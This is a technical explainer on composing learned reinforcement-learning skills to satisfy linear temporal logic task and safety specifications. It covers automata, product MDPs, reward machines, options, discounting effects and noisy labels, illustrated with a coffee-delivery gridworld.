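# Composing learned skills to satisfy temporal-logic task and safety specifications

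## Tasks in temporal logic, the automata that track them, and what counts as a guarantee

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward how to act. In one family of methods, the agent first learns skills, which are short behaviours such as walking to one room, and then sequences or combines them to carry out a longer task. A temporal-logic formula specifies which events must happen during the task, in which order, and which must not happen. Because the formula has an exact meaning, an engineer can check whether a given run satisfied it and ask how probable it is that the agent's next run will.

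Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for specifying concurrent programs, as De Giacomo and Vardi note in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) survey its use in robot learning in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. They say researchers became interested in it because neural-network controllers are hard to interpret and because reward functions and demonstrations cannot concisely define complex tasks that extend over time.

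The case for composing skills is that there are too many possible tasks to train a separate behaviour for each. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Skill Machines* that n basic true-or-false statements give 2^(2^n) different Boolean conditions that a task might require the agent to bring about, and as many that it might require the agent to maintain. With three statements, there are 256 conditions of each kind and so 65,536 pairs, some of them trivial. The hope is to learn a few skills and compose the rest from them zero-shot, meaning without further training on the new task.

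### The environment, the policy and the labels

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function, and a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. A value function gives the reward the agent can expect to collect from a state, or from a state and a first action, if it follows some policy afterwards. A discount factor γ ≤ 1 shrinks later rewards. A skill is a learned policy or value function for a short task.

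Much of the literature uses the small office gridworld from *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020). The agent moves one cell at a time in four directions. It picks up coffee by entering the cell with the coffee machine, delivers it by entering the office, and breaks a decoration by stepping on one. The running example here is that paper's task of fetching coffee and then reaching the office without ever stepping on a decoration. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) still uses this task as a benchmark, the easiest of its office tasks.

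A formula refers to propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state, rather than directly to grid coordinates. Here c means "at the coffee machine", o means "in the office", and d means "on a decoration". The labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true there, so L(s) = {c} at the coffee machine and L(s) = {} in an empty corridor. As the agent moves through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, it produces a trace of labels L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂) and so on, and the formula is a statement about that trace.

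The task is awkward for ordinary reinforcement learning because the order of events matters. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives an example in which the agent starts at cell (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and walks down two cells to the office at (4, 4). The trace is {}, {c}, {}, {}, {o}, and the agent earns a reward of 1. Had it walked straight down to the office, it would have earned nothing. The reward depends on more than position, so a policy based only on position cannot determine whether the agent should head for the coffee or the office.

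### Linear temporal logic

LTL formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and a few operators about time. In the standard semantics, a formula is true or false at a position in an infinite trace:

- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the following position.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later position.
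- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that one.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first position. The running example becomes

F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d.

The innermost part, F o, requires the agent to be at the office at some point, and X F o requires this at the next step or later. So c ∧ X F o holds when the agent is at the coffee machine and will be at the office at a later step. The outer F requires such a moment to occur. The last part, G ¬d, is the avoidance clause, the part of a specification that forbids certain propositions from becoming true. In the trace above, the required moment is position 1 (counting from 0), because c is true there and o is true at position 4.

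### From the formula to a task automaton

To follow a task, the agent needs a record of what remains to be done. One way to build this record is progression, which Bacchiani (2026) uses in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*. After each label, progression rewrites the formula into the requirement that the rest of the trace must still meet. In the running example, only four different requirements can arise, and these are the states of the task automaton, a finite-state machine that records how far the task has got and whether it has failed.

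| Automaton state | What the rest of the trace must meet | If d is true | If d is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee needed | F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d | go to failed | go to office needed if c is true, otherwise stay |
| Office needed | F o ∧ G ¬d | go to failed | go to accepted if o is true, otherwise stay |
| Accepted | G ¬d | depends on how long the clause binds | stay |
| Failed | false | stay | stay |

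The first row leads to the second when c is true and d is false. The agent may then count this visit to the coffee machine, which leaves F o, or wait for a later one, which leaves F(c ∧ X F o). Since F(c ∧ X F o) implies F o, the disjunction of the two simplifies to F o. A label containing both c and o leads only to "office needed", because the X operator requires an office visit at a later step.

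A small formula may need only four states, but in the worst case a deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the LTL formula. The new translation in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) matches this bound but does not improve it.

### How long "never" lasts

The third row of the table is ambiguous in a way that affects every guarantee. Once the coffee is in the office, the requirement not to break a decoration, G ¬d, remains. If this requirement applies forever, breaking a decoration next week would make a successful task count as failed, but if it applies only until acceptance, the task is over and later accidents do not count.

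*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) supplies the terms for this difference. A good prefix is a finite beginning of a trace such that every infinite continuation satisfies the formula; a bad prefix is one such that every infinite continuation violates it. A formula is co-safe if every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix, and it is a safety formula if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. F(c ∧ X F o) is co-safe because the trace up to the office visit is a good prefix. G ¬d is a safety formula, and no finite run can establish it, since the next label might contain d. The running example, which conjoins the two, has no good prefix under the infinite-trace semantics because appending {d} to any finite run makes it false. It is not a safety formula either, because an agent that avoids d but never fetches coffee violates it without producing a bad prefix.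 In the classification that Weinhuber and colleagues use, it is an obligation, a Boolean combination of co-safe and safety properties.

There are two ways to make a finite run sufficient. An engineer can write the limit into the formula:

¬d U (c ∧ ¬d ∧ X(¬d U (o ∧ ¬d))).

This requires the agent to stay off decorations until it has coffee, and then until it is in the office. The specification is co-safe, and its automaton is the one in the table with "accepted" as an absorbing state, which the automaton never leaves once it enters.

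The other way is to keep the formula and change the semantics. Finite-trace LTL, or LTLf, has the same syntax as LTL but evaluates formulas on traces that end. In De Giacomo and Vardi's definition, G φ requires φ at every position up to the last one, and X φ is false at the last position because there is no next step. A run therefore satisfies F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d if it reaches the office with coffee, has broken nothing and stops there, but a run that ends at the coffee machine fails. Some familiar formulas change meaning under this semantics. For example, G F o requires infinitely many office visits on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires only that the agent be in the office at the last position.

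Whether a finite trace satisfies a specification depends on when the trace stops, which varies between papers. In the office world of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the episode ends as soon as the agent delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration. *Safe and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Logical Policy Composition*, by Chen, Belardinelli and Goodall, similarly requires "never" to hold at every position up to acceptance. Bacchiani's episodes run to a fixed horizon. An agent that delivers the coffee at step 20 and breaks a decoration at step 30 succeeds under Toro Icarte and colleagues' rule but fails in a fixed 50-step episode like Bacchiani's.

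A clause that must hold forever requires an automaton with a different acceptance condition. A Büchi automaton processes an infinite trace and accepts it if the run visits accepting states infinitely often. The survey by Manganaris and colleagues gives the example of a patrol, G F O₁ ∧ G F O₂, in which a robot must keep visiting two offices. The automaton returns to its accepting state each time the robot completes the round. The running example keeps the four states in the table, and the only change is that d now leads from "accepted" to "failed". A trace meets the specification if the automaton enters "accepted" and remains there.

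The two readings can give very different satisfaction probabilities when transitions are random. Suppose that after the delivery the agent has a probability of at least 0.001 of slipping onto a decoration at each step, whatever it does. The probability that it has avoided decorations since the delivery is at most 0.37 after 1,000 steps and below 0.0001 after 10,000, and it tends to zero. The satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run of the policy meets the whole specification, is therefore exactly zero if the clause binds forever, even though the same policy may deliver the coffee safely in 99 runs out of 100. From here on, the clause in the running example binds until acceptance, which is also how most of the skill-composition literature uses G ¬d.

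### The product MDP

The automaton gives the agent the memory that position alone lacks. The product MDP is the decision process whose states pair an environment state s with an automaton state q. If δ(q, ℓ) denotes the automaton state that follows q on label ℓ, the transition probabilities are

p′((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment still moves at random, and the automaton follows deterministically. An office map of 12 by 9 cells has 108 positions, so with four automaton states the product has at most 432 states. The office cell paired with "coffee needed" is now a different state from the office cell paired with "office needed", so the policy can act differently in each.

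The label used in the formula is the label of the state the agent lands in. Bacchiani stresses this convention for random environments, where the action does not determine the next state. LTL and the machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues also differ slightly at the start of a run. LTL counts position 0, so an agent that starts on a decoration has already failed, whereas the machine receives its first label only after the first move.

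Because the construction preserves the probabilities of paths, the probability that a run satisfies a co-safe formula equals the probability that the product reaches an accepting state, as *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty* (2018) explains. Standard planning algorithms solve such reachability problems, and an optimal policy needs no memory beyond the pair (s, q). Reachability is not enough for general LTL. Xuan and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, note that the analysis must then consider which sets of states the run can keep revisiting.

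All of this assumes a deterministic automaton, or one whose choices are carefully restricted. A nondeterministic automaton may have to choose a transition before the rest of the run is known, and in a random environment that choice can turn out to be wrong. The product may then give the wrong satisfaction probability, according to *A Hierarchy of Nondeterminism* (2022).

A reinforcement learner also needs a reward, and the obvious choice is 1 on entering "accepted" and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected return then equals its probability of satisfying the formula, but only without discounting. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a short route of 5 moves succeeds with probability 0.8 while a detour of 11 moves always succeeds. The short route has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.52 and the detour 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so the optimal policy takes the short route even though it is less likely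 to succeed. Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume deterministic transitions so that the optimal policy is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

### Each stage is a reach-avoid task

While the automaton is in "coffee needed", the agent has one thing to reach and one to avoid. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, extract this pair mechanically from any automaton. For each step along a path to acceptance, they compute two Boolean formulas: one true of exactly the labels that cause the desired transition, and one true of the labels that lead to any other state, except the current one. The coffee stage yields "achieve c ∧ ¬d, avoid d" and the office stage "achieve o ∧ ¬d, avoid d". Each is a reach-avoid task, in which the agent must reach a target region without first entering an unsafe one. In LTL, the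 coffee stage is ¬d U (c ∧ ¬d).

Skills that the agent already has, such as "reach c" and "reach o", can fail in these stages because they were learned without the new task's safety constraints. Suppose the agent learned "reach c" from a reward of 1 at the coffee machine and 0 everywhere else. The machine is two cells to the west, a decoration stands in the cell between, and the way around takes four moves. With γ = 0.9, the direct path is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.73, so the optimal "reach c" skill walks over the decoration. More training will not change this, because the skill is already optimal for its original task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe the same failure with a simulated robot that has learned to go to a cylinder, to a button and to a blue region. When a new task forbids blue regions, each old skill will still cross one that lies in its path.

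Avoidance must therefore be part of how the skills are trained. Chen and colleagues train two value functions for every target. The direct one uses only a reward at the target, while the safe one adds a penalty when the agent breaks a constraint on the other labelled regions. They concede that policies built from the safe values alone are often too conservative. For example, a "reach o" skill that avoids every labelled region will go around the mail room even when the task allows the agent to pass through it.

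Splitting a task into stages can make it fail even when every skill respects the avoidance clause, because a skill can complete its stage and leave the agent in a dead end, a state from which it can no longer meet the rest of the specification. Jackermeier and colleagues built a test environment around this problem, in which all green zones vanish for the rest of the episode when the agent first enters a purple zone. In the office, the agent might choose the nearer of two coffee machines, only for a random gust to close the only door behind it. If μ(s) is the probability that the coffee skill finishes its stage safely in state s, the satisfaction probability of the two-stage policy is the sum over s of μ(s) times the probability that the office skill succeeds from s. Rescaling μ to sum to one gives the induced distribution, the distribution of states in which one skill ends and the next must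 begin. A high success rate for the office skill from the states where its training episodes began does not guarantee a high success rate from the induced distribution.

### Kinds of guarantee

Papers in this field use "guarantee" for statements of very different strength. Six kinds recur, each stated for a policy π and a formula φ.

| Kind | Statement |
|---|---|
| Certain satisfaction | Every run that π can produce satisfies φ |
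| Probability bound from every start state | From each permitted start state, π satisfies φ with probability at least p |
| Bound for one start distribution | If the start state comes from the distribution β, π satisfies φ with probability at least p |
| Statistical confidence statement | With probability at least 1 − α over the sampled data, the stated bound on the satisfaction probability is correct |
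| Convergence in the limit | As experience grows without bound, the learned policy approaches an optimal one |
| Measured success rate | In n test runs, π satisfied φ in k of them |

The main theorem of Nangue Tasse and colleagues guarantees with certainty that their composed policy is satisficing, meaning that it completes the task within its constraints, though not necessarily in the best way. The proof assumes that transitions are deterministic, that the skills are exactly optimal, and that the agent can bring about every condition on the automaton's edges from any state. When transitions are random, even satisfying the task with probability one is slightly weaker than certainty. For example, if an action has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, an agent that keeps trying will succeed with probability one, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees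 success.

A guarantee averaged over start states can hide a higher risk from some of them. In an example by Xuan and Wang, the environment draws one of two start states with equal probability, and the policy must reach a certain region with probability at least 0.9. Their policy reaches it with probability 1 from one start and 0.8 from the other, which averages to exactly 0.9, but the risk of failure from the worse start is twice what the constraint permits. In general, a bound p for a start distribution β limits the failure probability from a state s only to (1 − p)/β(s), which is too loose to be useful for rare states. This is a serious problem for composition because each skill after the first starts wherever the previous one left the agent.

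Xuan and Wang also separate the task from the constraint, maximising the probability of completing the task subject to a minimum probability of satisfying the constraint. A single satisfaction probability for F(c ∧ X F o) ∧ G ¬d combines the two, so a value of 0.9 may mean that one run in ten never delivers the coffee, which is a task failure, or that one in ten breaks a decoration, which is a safety failure.

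A confidence statement involves two probabilities, one about the runs and one about the data. If an evaluator runs a fixed policy for n independent episodes and a fraction f succeed, then by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the true satisfaction probability is at least f − √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) with confidence 1 − α. For 512 episodes and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.054. The statement applies only to that policy and the start distribution of those episodes.

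Convergence results apply to the learning process, not to any policy it has produced so far. Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for state-action pairs, converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every pair infinitely often. Toro Icarte and colleagues add that this guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table. A user who stops training after a million steps has no bound on the probability that the agent will break a decoration.

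Most experiments report measured success rates. Jackermeier and colleagues average over ten training runs with 512 test episodes each. Their method succeeds in 93% of episodes on their first navigation task (95% interval ±1 percentage point) and in 80% on one warehouse task (95% interval 71% to 88%). These intervals reflect uncertainty about the average across training runs, so a single trained policy may do worse than the lower end.

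A policy can also get a perfect score without having learned avoidance. Bacchiani shows that a policy may satisfy a formula with probability one because the situation a clause addresses never arose, or because the environment forced the outcome whatever the policy did. If no decoration stands near the shortest route to the coffee machine, the plain "reach c" skill will pass every test of the running example, but it will still walk over a decoration placed in its path.

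## Learning from the automaton with reward machines and options

If a learner ignores that each state of the product MDP pairs an environment state with an automaton state, it learns to reach the office separately with and without coffee, even though the corridors are the same. The methods below reduce this duplicated effort by giving the learner access to the automaton.

### The reward machine

A reward machine is a task automaton that also outputs rewards. For propositions P, environment states S and actions A, Toro Icarte and colleagues define it as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

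- U is a finite set of machine states, with initial state u₀.
- F is a separate finite set of terminal states, which end the episode.
- δᵤ maps a state in U and a label to the next state in U ∪ F.
- δᵣ assigns to each state in U a reward function over environment transitions (s, a, s′).

In a simple reward machine, δᵣ returns a number that depends only on the machine state and the label. This is enough for the running example. Let u₀ be "coffee needed" and u₁ be "office needed", and let F contain "accepted" and "failed".

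| Machine state | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | d is true | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | c is true, d is false | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | any other | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | d is true | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | o is true, d is false | accepted | 1 |
| u₁ | any other | u₁ | 0 |

Because U is finite, a reward machine can only distinguish histories that regular expressions can distinguish. It cannot, for example, count visits to a room without limit. According to *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), this is enough to express all of LTL over finite traces. It is not enough for LTL over infinite traces, as *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out. A machine with no terminal states can reward a patrolling robot for every round, but no finite number of rounds establishes that the robot will patrol forever. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring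 Language* (2025) lists extensions that give the machine a memory, such as a stack or counters.

A policy that is optimal for the machine is optimal for the task only if the machine allows every way of doing the task. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, give the example of an agent that can build a bridge either from wood and iron or from wood and grass. If an engineer writes the machine from a plan for the iron bridge, the agent earns nothing for building the grass one, even where grass is much closer. They instead build the machine from all partially ordered plans for the goal, and prove that its optimal policies earn at least as much as those of a machine built from any one such plan. A machine translated directly from a formula avoids this problem because its automaton accepts every trace that satisfies the formula.

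### Learning for every machine state at once

The simplest way to use a reward machine is to run Q-learning on the product MDP. The learner keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) for each environment state, machine state and action. After taking action a in (s, u), receiving reward r and arriving in (s′, u′), it moves q(s, u, a) a fraction of the way towards

r + γ max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′),

or towards r alone if u′ is terminal. Since the product is an ordinary finite MDP, Q-learning's convergence guarantee also holds here, provided that the learning rate decreases suitably.

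Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) uses each step to update the estimates for every machine state, not just the current one. Suppose the agent walks into the office before it has coffee. Ordinary Q-learning records only that this step earned nothing in u₀. CRM also uses the reward machine to work out that the same step in u₁ would have led to "accepted" with a reward of 1. The agent may therefore learn the way to the office before it first finds the coffee machine.

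CRM with a table of estimates converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as Q-learning. The proof by Toro Icarte and colleagues relies on the probability of moving from s to s′ being the same in every machine state, so that the invented experiences have the right distribution. That condition would fail if, say, a robot slipped more often while carrying a cup and the environment state did not record whether it was carrying one.

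In experiments from 2020, CRM quickly learned optimal policies for four office tasks and far outperformed plain Q-learning. Another experiment trained a simulated running robot to go back and forth between two points. With CRM, the robot completed nine laps per episode on average. The same neural-network learner without CRM did no better than random, even after 30 million steps. CRM needs more computation because it makes one update per machine state at each step.

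Knowing the reward machine helps less when a label does not fully determine the outcome. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (2025) considers a coffee machine that makes bad coffee 10% of the time. Delivering bad coffee earns a reward of 0.1 instead of 1. The paper uses a probabilistic reward machine, in which the same label can lead to different outcomes at random.

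### One option per transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) divides the task into options, which are skills defined by a set of states where the skill can start, a policy, and a rule for when it stops. HRM trains one option for each transition of the reward machine, and a higher-level policy chooses among the options available in the current machine state.

The option for moving from u to a target state uₜ receives the machine's reward, plus a bonus r⁺ if the machine moves to uₜ or an adjustment r⁻ if it moves to some other state. In the tabular experiments of Toro Icarte and colleagues, r⁺ was 1 and r⁻ was 0, so a coffee option that broke a decoration did not receive the bonus but received no further penalty.

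HRM can converge to a suboptimal policy even in a small finite problem, because each option ignores what comes after it. Suppose the office world has two coffee machines:

- Machine A is 3 moves from the start and 12 moves from the office.
- Machine B is 5 moves from the start and 4 moves from the office.

With γ = 0.9, the coffee option's discounted bonus is 0.9² = 0.81 at A and 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 at B, so it learns to go to A. The whole task then takes 15 moves and is worth 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23, while going through B would take 9 moves and be worth 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. The higher-level policy cannot correct this because it has only one option for moving from u₀ to u₁. CRM would learn to go to B because its estimate for the coffee stage includes the value of the office stage.

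Here the mistake only wastes time, but if a door may close behind the agent at the nearer machine, the mistake also lowers the probability of satisfying the specification.

The running robot showed the same effect. HRM's options drove it at full speed to each turning point, which it overshot, so it completed only about six laps, while CRM learned to slow down first. HRM did better when the robot had to run in one direction through a series of checkpoints and received the main reward only at the end. In that task, the best way to reach one checkpoint was also a good start towards the next, and the bonuses gave the learner some reward along the way.

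### Shaping rewards from the machine

In the running example, the agent earns nothing until it completes the whole task. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards. A potential function Φ assigns a number to each state, and the learner receives an extra reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at every step. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

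Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the machine alone. They treat the machine as a small deterministic MDP in which the agent can pick any label it likes, and find the value v(u) of each machine state by value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each value from those of its successors. With γ = 0.9, u₁ has value 1 because one label completes the task, and u₀ has value 0.9. The potential is Φ(u) = −v(u), with zero for terminal states. The extra rewards are then:

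- 0.09 for each step that stays in u₀, and 0.1 for each step that stays in u₁
- 0 for moving from u₀ to u₁
- 0.9 for ending the episode from u₀, and 1 for ending it from u₁, whether the agent succeeds or fails.

So the agent receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration on its first move. Every run starting in u₀ collects extra rewards with this same discounted sum. For example, an agent that wanders in u₀ forever collects 0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9. Shaping therefore adds no net incentive to fail and cannot change which policy is best, but it can still mislead an agent whose estimates of later rewards are poor. Giving "failed" a worse potential than "accepted" to fix this would violate the theorem's assumption that all terminal states have the same potential.

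In the 2020 experiments, shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in gridworlds but did not help in continuous environments. It also made HRM worse in the office world, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

### Sharing skills between tasks by progression

Before reward machines, *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPOPL, a method that uses progression to find skills that several tasks share. LPOPL starts from a set of co-safe formulas and progresses each one through the possible labels to collect every formula that could remain. It then learns one Q-function, or table of action values, for each distinct formula.

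Suppose one task is to fetch coffee and take it to the office, and another is to fetch mail and take it to the office, in both cases without stepping on a decoration before finishing. Once the agent has the coffee or the mail, the same formula remains:

¬d U (o ∧ ¬d).

The two tasks therefore share a Q-function for their last stage. LPOPL also updates all its Q-functions after every step, so the agent improves at the mail task while it is fetching coffee.

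Unlike HRM, LPOPL preserves overall optimality. The value of the coffee stage includes the value of the remaining formula, so the agent in the example above would go to machine B. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a task in a grid based on Minecraft, where the agent must collect wood and iron in either order and then use a factory. Learning the best policy for each subtask separately gives a longer route than learning the task as a whole.

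LPOPL shares a skill only when the remaining formulas match. This helps safety because a skill learned for F o, which ignores decorations, cannot be used for ¬d U (o ∧ ¬d). But it also limits reuse, since the agent must learn a new Q-function if a new task leaves a formula that is not in the collection. Skill machines avoid this by learning skill primitives for individual propositions and combining their values.

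### One option per subgoal

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) makes skills reusable by training one option for each subgoal, such as "coffee" or "office", independently of the automaton. It divides the specification into a liveness part (what must happen) and a safety part (what must not happen). The automaton tracks the liveness part. Safety propositions become penalties in the environment's reward function, so every option learns to avoid them.

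For a new task, the agent keeps its options and recomputes only the higher-level policy. Let s_g be the state where option g ends. In the simplest case, without discounting or outside events, the value of choosing g in environment state s and automaton state q is

Q(s, q, g) = R_g(s) + V(s_g, q′),

where R_g(s) is the expected reward while the option runs, q′ is the automaton state after it ends, and V is the value of the best choice from there. In the two-machine example, each coffee machine would be a separate subgoal. If each move costs 1, going through A is worth −3 − 12 = −15 and going through B is worth −5 − 4 = −9, so the planner chooses B.

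In the 2021 experiments, the agent needed 10 to 50 retraining steps to find a policy for a new task from options it had already learned. It needed no further experience of the environment.

The framework's main theorem says that the resulting policy satisfies the task specification and earns as much as the best policy that plans over individual actions. It requires optimal options and several other conditions:

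- Each subgoal is true in exactly one environment state.
- The agent can get from any environment state to any other.
- From every automaton state, some sequence of subgoals leads to acceptance.
- An optimal option always reaches its subgoal, and an optimal higher-level policy always reaches acceptance.

The conference version adds that every option can start in any state, though the researchers say that this is easy to relax.

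Araki and colleagues suggest meeting the last condition by making every reward negative and ending an episode only when the agent reaches its goal. An agent that never finishes then accumulates an infinitely negative return, so finishing is always better. This reasoning works only without discounting, and they ran their experiments without it. If γ = 0.9 and each step gives a reward of −1, never finishing gives a return of only −10, so an agent does better by waiting forever than by taking a penalty of 15 to cross a decoration that blocks the only route.

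The single-state condition explains why separate training does not cause HRM's problem. If the coffee option can end in only one state, the induced distribution is that one state, however the option is trained. The condition fails in continuous environments. In experiments with robot arms, the subgoals were spherical regions, and reward machines eventually obtained more reward than the options did, although they needed about ten times as many training steps. A policy for the whole task could swing the arm through one region on its way to the next.

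The theorem's guarantee is weaker for avoidance. Safety violations have a finite penalty and failing to finish has an infinite one, so if every route crosses a decoration, an agent following the optimal policy will break one. Araki and colleagues say that in this case their guarantee covers the liveness part but not the safety part. Even when a safe route exists, the agent will take it only if the penalty for a violation is high enough. If a safe detour takes 18 more moves than a direct route through one decoration, and each move has a penalty of 1, the penalty for breaking the decoration must exceed 18. Penalties also add up, so breaking three decorations is penalized three times as much as breaking one, while under the specification G ¬d both runs are simply violations.

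They suggest ending the episode at the first violation if safety matters more than finishing the task. But because their rewards are negative, ending the episode also stops the agent from accumulating them. The penalty for a violation would have to be larger than the total negative reward from completing the task, or the agent could get a higher return by committing a violation immediately.

Training the options independently also makes it hard for the safety rules to change during the task. A rule such as "stay out of the mail room until you have coffee" depends on the agent's progress, so the options must track additional safety states and learn a policy for each.

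### Why discounting favours the risky route

Q-learning or CRM can still converge to a policy that takes a quick, risky route over a slower, safer one, as in the earlier detour example. How close γ must be to 1 to prevent this depends on the routes. Suppose one takes 5 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, and the other takes 20 steps and always succeeds. A reward of 1 on step n is worth γⁿ⁻¹ at the start. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.59 and the long one 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14, so the optimal policy takes the short one.

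The long route becomes better when γ¹⁹ > 0.9 × γ⁴, which means γ¹⁵ > 0.9, or γ above about 0.993. If the short route succeeded 99% of the time, γ would have to exceed about 0.9993. More generally, if the routes take n₁ < n₂ steps and succeed with probabilities p₁ < p₂, the threshold is

γ = (p₁/p₂)^(1/(n₂ − n₁)).

No discount factor below 1 is therefore high enough for every environment. A related result is that most LTL objectives are not PAC-learnable, meaning that no fixed amount of experience is enough to find a nearly optimal policy with high confidence in every environment.

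Discounting acts as if the episode had a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step. Maximising the discounted reward is then the same as maximising the probability of finishing the task before the episode ends. With γ = 0.9, this imaginary episode lasts 10 steps on average, so the learner treats a 20-step route as likely to fail.

Reward shaping does not help, because it preserves the optimal policies of the discounted problem, so the risky route remains optimal. A penalty for failure can help in a particular case. If the short route's failures also occur on step 5, a penalty of 7 is just enough to make the agent take the long route. But with the same penalty, an agent whose only route succeeds 80% of the time would stay where it is, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 7 is negative.

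A policy's discounted value is still a useful lower bound on its satisfaction probability, because each successful run contributes at most 1 to the value and each failed run contributes 0. For the long route, this bound is only 0.14 with γ = 0.9 but 0.98 with γ = 0.999. A learner's estimate may exceed the policy's exact value, so the estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound.

### Deadlines and real-valued signals

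Researchers have recently extended reward machines to specifications with real-time deadlines. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces propositions with inequalities about measured quantities and attaches time intervals to its operators. An STL formula can require that whenever a robot arm reaches a target, it returns to the centre within 30 time steps.

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, translate signal temporal logic formulas into automata with clocks, so the machine's memory records both progress on the task and the time since each deadline started. They tested the method on five simulated control tasks, including a cart with a pole and several robot arms. Their agents quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 when the tasks had no deadline, and reached optimal or nearly optimal rates when a deadline was added. Agents that received a history of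 observations instead of the machine's memory did much worse with the deadline.

They also describe a discounting scheme intended to make the return match the satisfaction probability. The agent receives a small reward r whenever it is in an accepting state. The discount factor is 1 − r in accepting states and 1 − r² elsewhere. In the running example, a run that enters "accepted" after k steps and stays there has a return of (1 − r²)ᵏ, because the discounted rewards after acceptance add up to 1.

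The scheme reduces the preference for risky routes, but removes it only if r is small enough. For the two routes above, 1 − r² must exceed 0.993, so r must be below about 0.08. With r = 0.1, the value in the paper's worked example, the agent would still take the risky route. Bozkurt and colleagues' experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 everywhere for simplicity, which is also too low for this case.

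They prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the specification with probability one. But a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, so the result does not help with the running example, where every run needs several steps to reach acceptance. The machine's memory, which could hold 50 entries in the experiments, also limits the method, because any deadline that does not fit is treated as a failure.

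### When the labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the labelling function is always correct. In practice, a robot has to detect coffee machines and decorations with imperfect sensors. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) argues that this makes labelling functions necessarily noisy.

A single error can derail the rest of the run because its effect persists in the machine's state. If the agent falsely detects coffee, the machine moves to "office needed" and the agent goes to the office empty-handed. If it fails to detect a decoration, the machine can record a success for a run that violated the specification. Even a 1% chance of a false coffee detection at each step gives a 33% chance of at least one in 40 steps. During training, CRM can spread the error because it uses the same wrong label to update every machine state.

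Labeling errors also weaken any guarantee about the product MDP, because the guarantee applies to the detected labels, not the real ones. The satisfaction probabilities for the two can differ by at most the probability that some label in the run is wrong. If each step's label is wrong with probability 0.001, the difference over 40 steps is at most 0.04. With an error rate of 0.01, this bound rises to 0.4, which would make most guarantees useless.

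A better approach is for the agent to track its uncertainty. The problem then becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the agent must infer the full state from what it has observed. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) maintain a belief, which is a probability for each reward-machine state. If the agent starts in u₀ and is 90% sure that it has just reached the coffee machine, its belief becomes 0.9 for u₁ and 0.1 for u₀, ignoring other labels.

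The agent's confidence in a detection should depend on how common the event is. Suppose a sensor detects coffee machines with 99% accuracy, whether or not the agent is at one, but the agent is at one in only 1 step out of 100. By Bayes' rule, a detection is then correct only half the time.

This belief update treats errors at different steps as independent, which can make the agent overconfident. Suppose the agent stands for five steps in front of a poster that looks like a coffee machine, and each reading gives a 20% chance of coffee. Treating the readings as independent gives a belief of 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67 that it has found coffee, although all five come from the same poster. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) develops methods that predict the machine state directly instead of predicting each proposition separately.

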